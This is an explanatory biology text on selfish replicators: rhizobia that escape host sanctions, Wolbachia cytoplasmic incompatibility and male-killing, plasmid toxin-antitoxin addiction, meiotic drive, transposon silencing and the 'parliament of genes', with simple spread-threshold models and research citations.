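A strain that fixes no nitrogen is a defector only if it leaves more descendants by not fixing. Some strains may be ineffective only on certain plants. One strain that Wendlandt and colleagues tested improved the growth of two plant lines but not of the other two. Megan Frederickson argued in 2013 that there was little evidence for true cheats, and that plants probably did not evolve sanctions in response to them. A 2012 analysis by Maren Friesen found that, across many experiments, the rhizobia that helped plants most also tended to do best themselves.

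Sanctions may be a by-product of how plants feed their organs. A plant generally invests less in a root or fruit that brings little return, and it may likewise invest less in a nodule that supplies no nitrogen. Reviewers of the experiment by Daubech and colleagues raised the related possibility that plant cells with non-fixing bacteria do badly because they lack nitrogen, and that the bacteria inside them then do badly too, without any specific response to cheating.

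Other researchers have found strains that gain by helping less. Stephanie Porter and Ellen Simms reported in 2014 that less helpful strains left more descendants when each wild legume was given only one strain and so had no better one to favour. *Applying Reversible Mutations of Nodulation and Nitrogen-Fixation Genes to Study Social Cheating* reports that *Rhizobium etli* mutants with a disabled gene for controlling nitrogen fixation outcompeted normal bacteria in shared nodules. In 2025, Brar and colleagues reported that non-fixing bacteria in alfalfa can escape sanctions and grow as parasites.

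These findings can be reconciled. Friesen's result is what we would expect if sanctions usually work, because sanctions would make helpful strains more successful. A shortage of cheats in nature therefore shows only that cheating rarely benefits bacteria where plants can favour better strains. The laboratory mutants show that cheating can be advantageous, but not that this advantage is common in the wild.

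The by-product view can also explain much of what plants do to poor nodules. A nodule that fixes more nitrogen uses more energy, so it might draw in more carbon automatically. Underwood and Poole object that such a system would also reward bacteria that spent the energy on dividing, but this shows only that bacteria could exploit the system. The soybean experiment is better evidence against the by-product view, because nitrogenase in argon still uses energy, yet the treated nodules lost support. This suggests that the plant responds to nitrogen rather than to energy use alone.

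Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, looked for signs of a more active response. Nodules that could not fix nitrogen contained less sugar, leghaemoglobin and NCR peptide, and more of many proteins that plants use against disease. The plant therefore seems to do more than reduce the food supply. But nodules with normal bacteria showed a similar pattern when the researchers gave the plants a lot of nitrogen fertiliser, so part of the response may be how a plant shuts down any nodule it does not need.

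Bacteria in a nodule that loses the plant's support leave fewer descendants, whatever the reason the plant's response evolved. But the reason does affect which strains are likely to escape. If plants evolved the response to save resources, selection would do little to improve it against strains that take almost nothing from them. This may be true of the plants that Wendlandt and colleagues studied, because differences in how well ineffective strains did in shared nodules had no measurable effect on plant growth.

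Some nodule bacteria harm the plant but are not necessarily defectors. The French plant research institute IPS2 describes a strain of *Ensifer adhaerens* from *Medicago* nodules that competes strongly to form nodules, fixes no nitrogen and can kill the plant. It belongs to a group of bacteria that do not normally form this symbiosis, so it is probably an intruder rather than a partner that stopped cooperating.

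### What sanctions require

Sanctions work only if the plant can detect how much nitrogen each nodule supplies and act before the bacteria leave.

Fertiliser can interfere with the measurement. *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* found that fertilised *Lotus japonicus* plants treated fixing and non-fixing strains alike. They formed tiny nodules with few bacteria of either kind, so they wasted little on poor partners. In soybeans, however, Kiers found that added nitrate made sanctions more severe. The effect may depend on the species or the amount of nitrogen. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* suggests that bacteria could also interfere with the measurement by chemically altering the plant's metabolism, so that their success no longer depends on the benefit they provide.

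Attributing benefits to a particular strain depends on the nodule keeping strains apart, and plants differ in how well they use that separation. *Genetic variation in host selectivity* (2026) compared two *Medicago truncatula* hosts. Beneficial strains were more common in the large nodules of both, but the host with larger and more variable nodules was less selective. *Alfalfa varieties can weakly choose beneficial nitrogen-fixing bacteria* found only weak selectivity among strains from a single field. Breeding may have made some crops less selective than their wild ancestors, so results from farm varieties may understate how selective legumes can be.

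How long a plant has to sanction its bacteria depends on how the nodule ages. *Development of the reproductive population of nitrogen-fixing symbiotic bacteria* (2025) tracked dividing bacteria in alfalfa, whose nodules keep growing at the tip. The dividing population began to spread through the nodule at about seven weeks and occupied its whole length at three to four months. At twelve months, the older sections had collapsed and contained few fertile bacteria. Bacteria may therefore escape from the old end while the tip is still fixing nitrogen, and the plant cannot sanction them once they have left.

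## Wolbachia and other passengers that manipulate reproduction

Most rhizobia help legumes even though no plant inherits them. By contrast, insect mothers pass *Wolbachia*, which lives in about half of all insect species, to their young inside the egg, yet many strains kill embryos. The models of transmission predict that strictly inherited symbionts in a large host population will evolve to help their hosts, but in those models every host can pass its symbionts on. Male insects cannot pass on *Wolbachia* because mature sperm do not contain it.

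The infection therefore spreads whenever infected females leave more infected daughters than uninfected females leave uninfected ones. *Wolbachia* can spread by helping the females that carry it, by reducing how many young uninfected females have, or by killing its host's sons, which benefits her daughters. Mitochondrial genes that destroy pollen also spread through females at the expense of males.

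### How infected males kill the embryos of uninfected females

The most common of these effects is cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which some or all of the embryos die when an infected male mates with an uninfected female. The other three pairings produce normal numbers of young, although if both partners are infected, their strains must be compatible.

Oladipupo and Hochstrasser (2025), in *Deubiquitylases and nucleases in bacterial symbiont-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility*, trace the effect to two neighbouring bacterial genes, *cifA* and *cifB*. In the account they favour, bacteria in the testes make the protein CifB, which enters the nuclei of developing sperm. Mature sperm no longer contain the bacteria, but they carry CifB into the egg. There it prevents the father's DNA from being fully copied before the first cell division, so his chromosomes fail to separate cleanly and the embryo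 usually stops developing. If the mother is infected, her bacteria have supplied the egg with CifA, which binds to CifB and neutralises it.

Researchers put the genes into fruit flies and mosquitoes. Males with *cifB* alone, or with both genes for some strains, caused incompatibility without any bacteria. Females with *cifA* alone produced eggs that survived it. CifB also slows the growth of yeast, and the matching CifA restores it. When researchers altered the surfaces where the two proteins touch, CifA no longer protected yeast or fly embryos.

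According to a rival account, the proteins damage the sperm's DNA packaging in the testes and need not travel to the egg. *The Cif proteins from Wolbachia prophage WO modify sperm genome integrity* supports this view. The two sides disagree partly because they have found the proteins in different places. One team detected CifB beside the father's chromosomes in fertilised fly eggs, while another, working with a different strain, found neither protein in early embryos. Nobody has yet observed CifA bound to CifB in a developing embryo. The next calculation assumes only what both accounts accept, that infected males harm uninfected eggs and infected mothers prevent the harm.

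### The frequency above which the infection spreads

Suppose that infected females pass the bacterium to all their young but lay fewer eggs, by a proportion c. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, a proportion k of the embryos die. If a fraction p of each sex is infected and mating is random, an infected female leaves 1 − c offspring for every one that a female would leave in an uninfected population. An uninfected female mates with an infected male with probability p, so she leaves 1 − pk. The infection spreads when 1 − c is greater than 1 − pk, which means that

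p > c/k.

With a cost of 5 per cent and half the embryos killed, the threshold is 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent.

| Share of insects infected | Offspring of an infected female | Offspring of an uninfected female | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.975 | declines |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | holds level |
| 20% | 0.95 | 0.90 | spreads |
| Nearly 100% | 0.95 | 0.50 | completes its spread |

Once every insect carries the bacterium, no embryos die from incompatibility, but females lay 5 per cent fewer eggs than their uninfected ancestors and have gained nothing in return. The loss is greater partway through the spread, when half the insects are infected and the average female leaves 15 per cent fewer offspring than before the infection arrived.

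Public health programmes have used the threshold to establish *Wolbachia* in *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads dengue, because the bacterium makes it less able to transmit viruses. The strains they use harm the mosquito, so a few carriers could not have started the spread. *Why Wolbachia-induced cytoplasmic incompatibility is so common* (Turelli, Katznelson and Ginsberg, 2022) reports that large releases carried the infection past the threshold and that it has stayed in nearly all the mosquitoes for more than a decade.

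Wild infections presumably begin with very few insects, and while infected males are rare, incompatibility has little effect. A harmful strain could pass the threshold by chance, but this is unlikely in a large population. Turelli and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 females in which one was infected and incompatible matings killed every embryo. A strain that reduced egg-laying by 5 per cent took over in 0.2 per cent of cases, and one that reduced it by 1 per cent did so in about 2.4 per cent. A strain that increased egg-laying by 1 per cent took over in about 5 per cent. Most lasting infections therefore probably start with strains that help their hosts or do them little harm.

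### Twenty years in Californian fruit flies

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a *Wolbachia* strain spread more than 700 kilometres northward through Californian populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*. In laboratory tests at the time, infected females laid 15 to 20 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones. *From Parasite to Mutualist* (Weeks, Turelli and colleagues, 2007) reports egg counts from flies collected in 2002 and 2004, some of which were cured with an antibiotic for comparison. By 2004, infected females laid about 10 per cent more eggs than uninfected ones. Flies from a line kept in the laboratory since 1988 still laid fewer eggs when infected, so a change in method probably doesn't explain the reversal.

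The researchers then used repeated crosses to put the 1988 bacteria into flies with the 2004 nuclear genes, and the 2004 bacteria into flies with the 1988 nuclear genes. The number of eggs depended on which bacteria the flies carried, and their nuclear genes had no detectable effect. *Wolbachia* had evolved to do less harm over about 200 fly generations, as theory predicts for a symbiont that mothers pass on.

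The size of the change outside the laboratory is less certain. Infected wild-caught females laid about 8 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones in 1988–1989 and about 3 per cent more in 1992–1993, but the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Weeks and colleagues had no later counts from wild females.

*Rapid Sequential Spread of Two Wolbachia Variants in Drosophila simulans* argues that the strain was already beneficial overall when it spread. About 4.5 per cent of an infected wild female's eggs lack the bacterium, so she would have to lay about 5 per cent more eggs than an uninfected female for a rare infection to increase. Neither field estimate is that high. The best support for the argument is the speed of the spread, which Turelli and colleagues put at about 100 kilometres a year. Harmful strains in *Aedes aegypti* advance about 100 metres a year, although the two insects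 disperse over similar distances. A beneficial strain could spread from a few flies accidentally carried to a new area by people, while a harmful strain would need enough arrivals to pass the threshold. The benefit may be something not measured by counting eggs, such as protection against viruses.

Incompatibility did not weaken over the same period. When young infected males mated with uninfected females, about 92 per cent of the embryos still died, and the tests could have detected a change of 8 per cent or more. Inheritance through mothers had reduced the harm to infected females, but not to uninfected females that mated with infected males.

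### Why selection neither strengthens nor weakens incompatibility

A *Wolbachia* mutant that lost *cifB* but kept *cifA* would no longer kill embryos. Bacteria in males would leave no descendants with or without the mutation. Females carrying the mutant could still mate safely with any male, and they would benefit as much as other infected females when unmutated strains kill embryos. Killing embryos therefore gives the ancestor no advantage over the mutant, and whichever one lets females produce more infected young will spread. In a population divided into small groups, killing embryos does bring a slight advantage, but Turelli and colleagues report that an increase of about 0.1% in female reproduction is usually enough to outweigh it.

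The genes have decayed as expected from this argument. *Wolbachia* strains have repeatedly lost the ability to cause incompatibility, usually while keeping the ability to protect against it. Even so, about half of the tested strains cause incompatibility.

Turelli and colleagues attribute this to selection among strains that move between host species. At least eight *Drosophila* species acquired close relatives of the Californian strain within about 15,000 years, although the flies' lineages began to separate about 25 million years ago. The bacteria must therefore have crossed between species, either when related species interbred or by other routes, possibly including parasitic wasps. Strains that cause incompatibility have more chances to cross because they are more common within each species. If incompatible matings kill 22 per cent of embryos and no more than 5 per cent of infected mothers'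 eggs lack the bacterium, a beneficial strain settles at a frequency of at least 80 per cent. The best-studied strains that don't cause incompatibility rarely exceed 40 per cent.

Incompatibility should also help a strain persist if conditions change and the strain becomes harmful. In simulations, strains that caused incompatibility lasted much longer, but Turelli and colleagues assumed extreme swings in the bacterium's effect on its host and had no field data for choosing realistic ones. Still, there is strong evidence that *Wolbachia* moves between species, so it is strictly inherited only over short periods. Over thousands of years, its success also depends on reaching new species.

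### Killing sons

Male-killing can spread even a rare infection if the deaths help the dead males' sisters. Suppose an uninfected mother raises 50 daughters and 50 sons. An infected mother loses all her sons but raises 55 daughters, because they have less competition for food. The infection increases by 10 per cent in a generation, although the infected mother raises only 55 young instead of 100.

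In some ladybirds, newly hatched infected females eat their dead brothers, which gives them a first meal that uninfected females lack. Infected females could also benefit from being unable to mate with their brothers. *Uncovering the hidden players in Lepidoptera biology* points out that these explanations work poorly for butterflies that lay their eggs singly, since the young rarely meet their siblings. What infected females gain in those species is unknown.

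The bacteria must kill males without killing the females that carry them. Male fruit flies have one X chromosome and females have two, and a group of proteins makes the male's single X more active to compensate. *Spiroplasma*, another inherited bacterium, makes a protein called Spaid that damages the X chromosome that these proteins are acting on (Hornett, Kageyama and Hurst, 2022, *Sex determination systems as the interface between male-killing bacteria and their hosts*). When researchers engineered females to assemble the same group of proteins, infected ones died too.

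Male-killing strongly selects for resistance in the host. A mother that loses her sons loses about half her offspring, and this selection grows stronger as males become scarce. Every insect born from a mating has one father and one mother, so if there are 100 females for every male, the average male leaves 100 times as many offspring as the average female. A gene that keeps infected sons alive then has an enormous advantage.

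In Samoa, 99 per cent of female *Hypolimnas bolina* butterflies carried a male-killing *Wolbachia* in 2001, and there was about one male for every 100 females. By 2006, the sexes were almost equally common. Charlat, Hornett and colleagues (2007), in *Extraordinary Flux in Sex Ratio*, report that the switch took fewer than ten generations. The bacterium was still there, but a host gene now kept it from killing males. One copy of this gene is enough to save a male. When researchers bred the gene out of infected butterflies, the sons started dying again, so *Wolbachia* had not lost the ability to kill them.

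Strong selection can spread a defence quickly, but only once the right mutation exists, so the speed of the recovery gives too favourable an impression of the host's defences. Historical records suggest that Samoa had very few males for more than a century, or about 400 butterfly generations. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues, 2019) puts the delay before suppression at 800 to 1,000 generations across several populations. The study tested whether suppression was slow to evolve because it required mutations in several parts of the genome, but found that a single region was involved. The suppressor on Samoa probably arrived with an immigrant butterfly, since it lies in the same part of the genome as the one in Southeast Asia, where some populations had it more than a hundred years ago.

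The bacterium also remained harmful after suppression. According to *The joint evolutionary histories of Wolbachia and mitochondria in Hypolimnas bolina*, the same strain causes cytoplasmic incompatibility once infected males survive. Those males effectively sterilise uninfected females, which keeps the infection common.

### Whether "manipulation" is the right word

Biologists usually say that *Wolbachia* manipulates its hosts, which implies that the bacterium gains and the host loses. Hoffmann and Cooper argue that researchers often assume the host's loss instead of measuring it. In their view, a strain that causes incompatibility must first become common, normally by helping the females that carry it, and incompatibility helps it spread only after that. Calling the bacterium a parasite therefore overlooks the benefit that allowed it to spread. They consider male-killing a better example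 of manipulation, because hosts have evolved suppressors, which suggests that they do better without it. But even a male-killer may help its host in other ways, they add, as *Spiroplasma* can by protecting flies from parasitic wasps.

Their argument is persuasive about how infections begin, and it is a good reason not to infer harm from dead embryos alone, but it does not establish that strains causing incompatibility benefit their hosts overall. Once a strain is common, incompatibility can maintain it even if the original benefit disappears, as the harmful infections in *Aedes aegypti* show. Because the dead embryos belong to uninfected mothers, a strain can benefit the females that carry it while harming the population as it spreads. Comparing how many eggs infected and uninfected females lay would miss these deaths.

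### Plasmids that poison the cells that lose them

Plasmids that carry genes for a toxin and its antidote also persist by harming the bacteria that lose them. When a bacterium divides, one daughter cell sometimes receives no copy of the plasmid. That cell still inherits some toxin and antidote from its parent, but the antidote breaks down first and the remaining toxin harms the cell.

Biologists inferred this process in the 1980s from experiments on whole cultures, and some later doubted it. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argued that the early experiments had produced little evidence that natural amounts of toxin kill cells. Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024), in *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*, settled much of the dispute by filming individual *E. coli* cells with a fluorescent label on their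 plasmids. Cells lost a toxin-carrying plasmid 31 times in about 30,000 divisions, and lost a plasmid without the toxin 29 times in a similar number. The toxin therefore does not prevent the plasmid's loss, but it damages the DNA of cells that have lost it.

To observe more losses, the researchers gave the cells an enzyme that cut up the plasmid on command. Of 41 cells that lost the toxin-carrying plasmid, 22 left no growing colony, and the other 19 recovered by repairing their DNA. Six other toxin-antidote pairs were deadlier, with survival ranging from about 4 per cent down to 0.01 per cent.

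Such a cell lacks the plasmid whether it lives or dies, as *A mathematician’s guide to plasmids* notes. Killing it helps the plasmid only if the death leaves more room or food for cells that still carry the plasmid, or removes a rival plasmid. In *The combination of active partitioning and toxin-antitoxin systems is most advantageous*, Effe, Santer and colleagues (2025) put two competing kinds of plasmid into the same *E. coli* cells. Plasmids with a toxin and antidote displaced otherwise similar plasmids that cells often lost by accident. A daughter cell that inherited only the rival was vulnerable to the toxin, and its death destroyed the rival too. Plasmids did best when they also carried genes that distribute copies to both daughter cells.

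Cytoplasmic incompatibility kills eggs that fail to inherit *Wolbachia* from an infected mother, just as a plasmid's toxin kills daughter cells that fail to inherit the plasmid. If the toxin–antidote account is right, the mechanisms are also similar, except that in cytoplasmic incompatibility the toxin comes from the father and the antidote from the mother. Some bacteria carry genes related to *cifA* and *cifB* on plasmids. Certain nuclear genes also spread by pairing a toxin with its antidote.

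### Dependence made by service and by poisoning

Aphids need *Buchnera* for its amino acids, whereas a bacterium needs its plasmid's antidote only because the plasmid also makes the toxin.

Removing the passenger harms the host in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by removal alone. A better test is to block the suspected poison. The toxin that Fraikin and Van Melderen studied attacks gyrase, an enzyme bacteria need to manage their DNA. Cells with a toxin-resistant mutant gyrase survived normally after losing the plasmid. One mutation removed the need for the plasmid, whereas no known mutation lets an aphid replace everything that *Buchnera* provides.

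With cytoplasmic incompatibility, a female's need for *Wolbachia* depends on whether the males around her are infected. *Mechanisms Promoting the Long-Term Persistence of a Wolbachia Infection* studied a laboratory population of *Drosophila melanogaster* in which infection had almost no effect on how many eggs females laid. But cured females kept with infected males had 37 per cent lower fitness than infected females. If the researchers had cured the males as well, the females would have lost almost nothing. The population as a whole could therefore do without *Wolbachia*, even though no single female can safely lose it while the males around her carry it.

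Some cases do not fit either category. In certain *Ostrinia* moths, the sons of infected mothers die, but if researchers cure a mother, her daughters die instead. Moths of the same species that have never carried *Wolbachia* have surviving offspring of both sexes. Hornett and colleagues describe the suggestion that the bacterium took over a signal for female development and the moth's own gene for that signal then decayed. If so, *Wolbachia* now provides an essential service, but only because it made the moth's own gene unnecessary. Hoffmann and Cooper object to calling such cases "addiction", since hosts do not seek out their symbionts. They prefer "evolutionary dependency", but that term does not distinguish service from poisoning.

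A single replicator can also create both kinds of dependence. Effe and colleagues discovered a toxin and antidote in a family of plasmids that spread antibiotic resistance among disease-causing bacteria. During antibiotic treatment, a bacterium needs such a plasmid for resistance. After treatment, the resistance is no longer useful, but a bacterium that loses the plasmid may still die from its toxin.

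## Selfish genes in the nucleus and the defences against them

The genes in a cell's nucleus are replicators too, and a few of them spread at the organism's expense, as *Wolbachia* and toxin-carrying plasmids can. Most of an animal's thousands of genes spread only by helping it reproduce, mainly because of how sexual organisms divide their genes among their offspring.

### Why most genes cooperate

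Most animals and plants have two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and put only one into each egg or sperm. Meiosis, the cell division that does this, normally gives both copies an equal chance. A gene variant that a mouse inherited from one parent therefore reaches, on average, half of the mouse's young. The variant can leave more copies only if the mouse has more young, and the same is true of all the mouse's other genes. As *Selfish migrants* puts it, this aligns the interests of the organism and its genome.

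Meiosis also shuffles genes. The two copies of a chromosome swap segments, a process called recombination, and different chromosomes pass to the offspring independently. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked, meaning an offspring that inherits one has only an even chance of inheriting the other. Genes close together on the same chromosome are linked and are usually inherited together.

Sex also gives harmful genes a way to spread. In an asexual species, a harmful gene stays in one line of descent, like a symbiont transmitted only vertically, and lines without the gene out-reproduce the line that carries it. Sex carries the gene into other lines, much as horizontal transmission carries a symbiont into new hosts. *Selfish genetic elements* cites evidence that several kinds of selfish DNA depend on sex between unrelated individuals to spread. But self-fertilising species don't always carry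 less selfish DNA, because they tend to have smaller effective populations, in which selection removes harmful DNA less efficiently.

### Two ways to reach more than half the offspring

Meiotic drive occurs when a gene, or a block of linked genes, gets into more than half of the successful eggs, sperm or spores. The best-known driver in mammals is the mouse *t* haplotype, a variant of about a third of chromosome 17. According to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, males with one *t* chromosome and one ordinary chromosome pass the *t* chromosome to 90 to 100 per cent of their young. Females pass it to half of theirs.

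These males make equal numbers of sperm with the *t* chromosome and sperm with the ordinary one. Several genes on the *t* chromosome act early in sperm development, so their products can affect both kinds. These products disturb a protein that controls how the sperm's tail beats. The *t* chromosome also carries a gene whose product stays inside the sperm that inherit it and partly restores normal swimming. Sperm with the ordinary chromosome lack this protection, and *Bypassing Mendel's First Law* reports that they move vigorously but make little progress.

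In *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*, Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017) showed that in fission yeast, a single-celled fungus, the gene *wtf4* kills the spores that do not inherit it. This one gene encodes both a poison and an antidote, because the cell can start reading it at either of two points. The shorter protein is the poison, which reaches every spore, and the longer one is the antidote, which protects only the spores that carry the gene. *Veni, vidi, vici* counts 25 *wtf* genes in the standard laboratory strain, though only some of them are drivers.

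### When a rare driver spreads

While a driver is rare, nearly every carrier has one copy and mates with a non-carrier. In a population of constant size, the average individual has two offspring. Suppose that carrying the driver reduces this number by a proportion c, and that a fraction k of the carrier's offspring inherit the driver. Each copy then leaves 2k(1 − c) copies in the next generation, and the driver spreads when

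2k(1 − c) > 1.

An ordinary gene is passed to half of a carrier's offspring (k = 0.5), so it spreads only if it helps the organism. A driver passed to 90 per cent of them (k = 0.9) spreads unless it reduces its carriers' reproduction by more than 1 − 1/1.8, or 44 per cent.

This condition applies to a driver that acts in both sexes. If the driver acts only in males, as the *t* haplotype does, half of its copies are in females, which pass it on with the usual probability of 0.5. The condition then becomes (k + 0.5)(1 − c) > 1.

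| Share of offspring that inherit the driver from a driving parent | Highest cost at which it spreads, driving in both sexes | Highest cost at which it spreads, driving in males only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 17% | 9% |
| 75% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 44% | 29% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |

Killing rivals can itself account for much of the fitness loss c. A *wtf* gene that kills every spore without it has a k of 1 but destroys half of the parent's spores, so 2k(1 − c) is exactly 1. While rare, such a gene gains nothing unless the deaths help the survivors, as with a plasmid's toxin. Its advantage grows as it becomes common and kills a larger share of the spores that lack it, much as cytoplasmic incompatibility favours *Wolbachia* more as the infection spreads. The *t* haplotype spreads more easily while rare, because a male mouse makes far more sperm than he needs and can lose half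 of them with little effect on his litters.

A driver can also do more harm as it becomes common. Mouse embryos with two copies of the same *t* variant usually die, and *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters were 40 per cent smaller when both parents carried the haplotype. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, explain that if only these deaths limited its spread, a *t* haplotype with 90 per cent transmission should settle at a third of all copies of the chromosome, and two-thirds of mice would carry it. In wild populations, it usually makes up only 5 to 15 per cent of the copies.

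### Transposons and the RNAs that silence them

A meiotic driver displaces its rival at one place in the genome, while transposons insert themselves at new places. Transposons and their remains make up nearly half of the human genome. The cell copies retrotransposons into RNA, and an enzyme turns that RNA back into DNA and inserts it elsewhere, leaving the original in place. Other transposons make an enzyme that cuts them out and pastes them into a new site. Moving this way can still increase their number, because the cell often repairs the gap by copying a matching chromosome that still contains the transposon. A parent with copies on several chromosomes passes at least one to more than half of its offspring. Many insertions do little harm, but some break a gene the organism needs.

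The *P* element, a cut-and-paste transposon, spread rapidly through wild populations of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the twentieth century. Laboratory strains that geneticists had collected earlier lacked it. *Invasion of the P elements* recounts how Margaret Kidwell and John Sved independently found that crossing wild males with laboratory females produced offspring with broken chromosomes, new mutations and poor fertility, while the reverse cross produced normal offspring. Both crosses passed *P* elements to the offspring, so wild mothers had to be adding something protective to their eggs.

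*piRNA-Guided Transposon Silencing and Response to Stress in Drosophila Germline* identifies the protective factor as piRNAs, short RNAs that guide silencing proteins to matching sequences. Flies make them from regions of the genome called piRNA clusters. As the *P* element inserts itself around the genome, a copy eventually lands in a cluster. The fly then makes matching piRNAs, which can silence the element's copies elsewhere. *The Intricate Evolutionary Balance between Transposable Elements and Their Host* adds that mothers put piRNAs into their eggs, where they trigger the production of more. The host therefore does not need a new gene for each new transposon, and a transposon that moves more often is likely to land in a cluster sooner.

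Newer invasions suggest that piRNAs are only part of the defence. The *P* element reached a second species, *Drosophila simulans*, this century. *Levels of P-element-induced hybrid dysgenesis in Drosophila simulans* (Paulouskaya, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) found no correlation in that species between the damage in crosses and the amount of matching piRNA. Laboratory populations of *Drosophila erecta* may fail to establish an effective piRNA-based defence when researchers release the element into them. In *Experimentally evolving Drosophila erecta populations …*, the number of copies at first grew by about 22 per cent per generation, which means it doubled every three and a half generations.

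Defective copies of the transposon may also stop an invasion. *Rapid emergence of non-autonomous elements may stop P-element invasions* followed three laboratory populations of *D. melanogaster* for more than 100 generations after introducing the element. Shortened copies that could not make the cutting enzyme soon appeared. Enzyme from intact copies can still move them, so they parasitize intact copies, as mitochondrial genomes with deletions parasitize intact genomes. If the shortened copies become common enough, little working enzyme remains.

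### Restraining transposons or using them

Mammals have a further defence in the KRAB zinc-finger proteins. Each contains a row of small segments called zinc fingers, which typically bind three DNA letters each, so a long row recognises a long, specific sequence. The protein's KRAB domain attracts another protein, KAP1, which brings in enzymes that silence the nearby DNA. *Genetic features and genomic targets of human KRAB-zinc finger proteins* (de Tribolet-Hardy, Thorball and colleagues, 2023) counts 378 of these proteins in humans and dates the gene family to more than 400 million years ago.

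Biologists disagree about whether these proteins mainly restrain transposons or help the host to use them. *KRAB-zinc finger protein gene expansion in response to active retrotransposons* takes the first view and notes that mouse embryonic stem cells without KAP1 reactivate their transposons and die. *The Role of Transposable Elements of the Human Genome* reports that species with more retroviruses in their genomes have more zinc-finger genes. That correlation fits either view, since a genome with more transposons gives the host more material to use.

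The history of the protein ZNF93 is better evidence for restraint. It silenced a family of retrotransposons called L1 in our ancestors. *Dynamic Signatures of the Epigenome* describes how some L1 elements lost a stretch of 129 letters of DNA, escaped the protein and began a new wave of copying. Losing that stretch helped them only because the protein had been holding them back.

De Tribolet-Hardy and colleagues emphasise the second role. Many transposons contain sequences that can switch genes on, and a protein that silences such a sequence in some cells but not others gives the host a new way to regulate nearby genes. *Transcriptome analyses of tumor-adjacent somatic tissues reveal genes co-expressed with transposable elements* found that zinc-finger genes and transposons tended to be active together, the opposite of what we would expect if the proteins simply silenced transposons. But the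 pattern was a poor match for the proteins' known binding sites, and cells might make more of the proteins because transposons have become active.

Each view may be right about a different stage. Restraint better explains why the family kept growing, since each new wave of transposons would favour proteins that recognise it. Use may explain why hosts keep a protein after its original target has stopped moving. *Transposable Elements Continuously Remodel the Regulatory Landscape, Transcriptome, and Function* supports this order by suggesting that the transposons now serving as gene switches had first escaped silencing by these proteins.

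### The parliament of genes

In 1971, the biologist Egbert Leigh proposed a general reason why genomes suppress their selfish genes. A driver benefits itself and the genes linked to it, but the harm it does to the organism affects all the organism's genes. A mutation elsewhere in the genome that stops the driver can therefore spread. Such a mutation is likely to appear eventually, because far more genes lose from the driver than gain from it. Leigh called this majority a "parliament of genes".

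*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) turned the argument into a model of genes that spread by distorting some trait of the organism. For example, a gene on a male's X chromosome can kill the sperm that carry his Y chromosome, so that all his offspring are daughters who inherit his X. In the simplest version of the model, a distorter that acts in both sexes spreads under the condition derived above. Once it is common, a suppressor on another chromosome spreads if it lowers its carriers' fitness by less than the distorter does.

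Weak distorters may therefore escape the suppression that strong ones attract. In Scott and West's example, suppression reduces an organism's reproduction by 15 per cent. By their formulas, distorters that reach up to about 63 per cent of offspring then persist, while suppressors eliminate stronger ones. If suppression reduced reproduction by 1 per cent, the limit would be about 52 per cent. Scott and West expect the real loss to be small, because one well-studied suppressor in flies simply destroys the distorter's RNA.

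Distorters also tend to evolve to be strong enough for suppressors to spread. While nothing suppresses them, a stronger version displaces a weaker one as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. A weak distorter may therefore go unsuppressed only until a stronger mutant replaces it.

The right suppressor may not exist when a distorter appears, so Scott and West also calculated how much of the time a distorter would be active. If a fraction θ of all genes would gain from a particular distortion, and new distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the trait is distorted for about θ/(1 − θ) of the time. In human females, an estimated 4 per cent of genes would gain from a bias toward daughters, so that bias would be present about 4 per cent of the time. Genome size makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more of both kinds of mutation.

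But a low average can still include long episodes. With the mutation rates in one of their examples, a suppressor takes at least 100,000 generations to appear. The formula also assumes that all genes in the majority are equally able to produce a suppressor. In the Samoan butterflies, nearly all nuclear genes would have gained from suppressing the male-killing *Wolbachia*, but the suppressor seems to have come from an immigrant butterfly.

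### Drivers that the rest of the genome has checked

The clearest recent case is an X-chromosome driver called *Paris* in *Drosophila simulans*. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes how it spread from southeast Africa as far as Egypt over about two decades and left populations with far more females than males. Suppressors on the Y and other chromosomes followed within years and restored the sex ratio, as the model predicts for a strong distorter.

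The model does not cover transposons, or drivers that disable rival sperm without distorting a trait. Such drivers gain nothing from the harm they do to the organism, so selection also favours versions of them that do less harm. Leigh's wider argument still applies to them, and researchers have tested it on *Segregation Distorter*, a driver on chromosome 2 of *D. melanogaster*. It destroys sperm whose chromosome 2 has many repeats of a short DNA sequence called *Responder*, so it reaches nearly all of a male's offspring. Yet fewer than 10 per cent of the chromosomes in each population carry it.

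A fly population could resist this driver by losing the *Responder* repeats or by suppressing the killing. *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* (Chang, Handler and colleagues, 2025) looked for both defences in 90 inbred strains from North Carolina. Only two strains seemed to lack a sensitive target. The researchers crossed the other 88 with flies carrying a version of the driver that every offspring inherits unless something suppresses it. For 74 of those strains, fewer than 90 per cent of the offspring inherited it.

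One suppressor on the X chromosome raised the average number of offspring from males with the driver from 104 to 225. Stopping the driver therefore benefits genes elsewhere in the genome, as Leigh argued.

The same numbers suggest another reason why *Segregation Distorter* is rare. Without the suppressor, nearly all of the 104 offspring inherited the driver. With it, slightly more than half of the 225 did, so at least as many offspring carried the driver. Killing rival sperm therefore brought the driver no extra copies here. The gain may be larger in nature, because each male in the test had two females for 12 days and may have used up more sperm than a wild male would.

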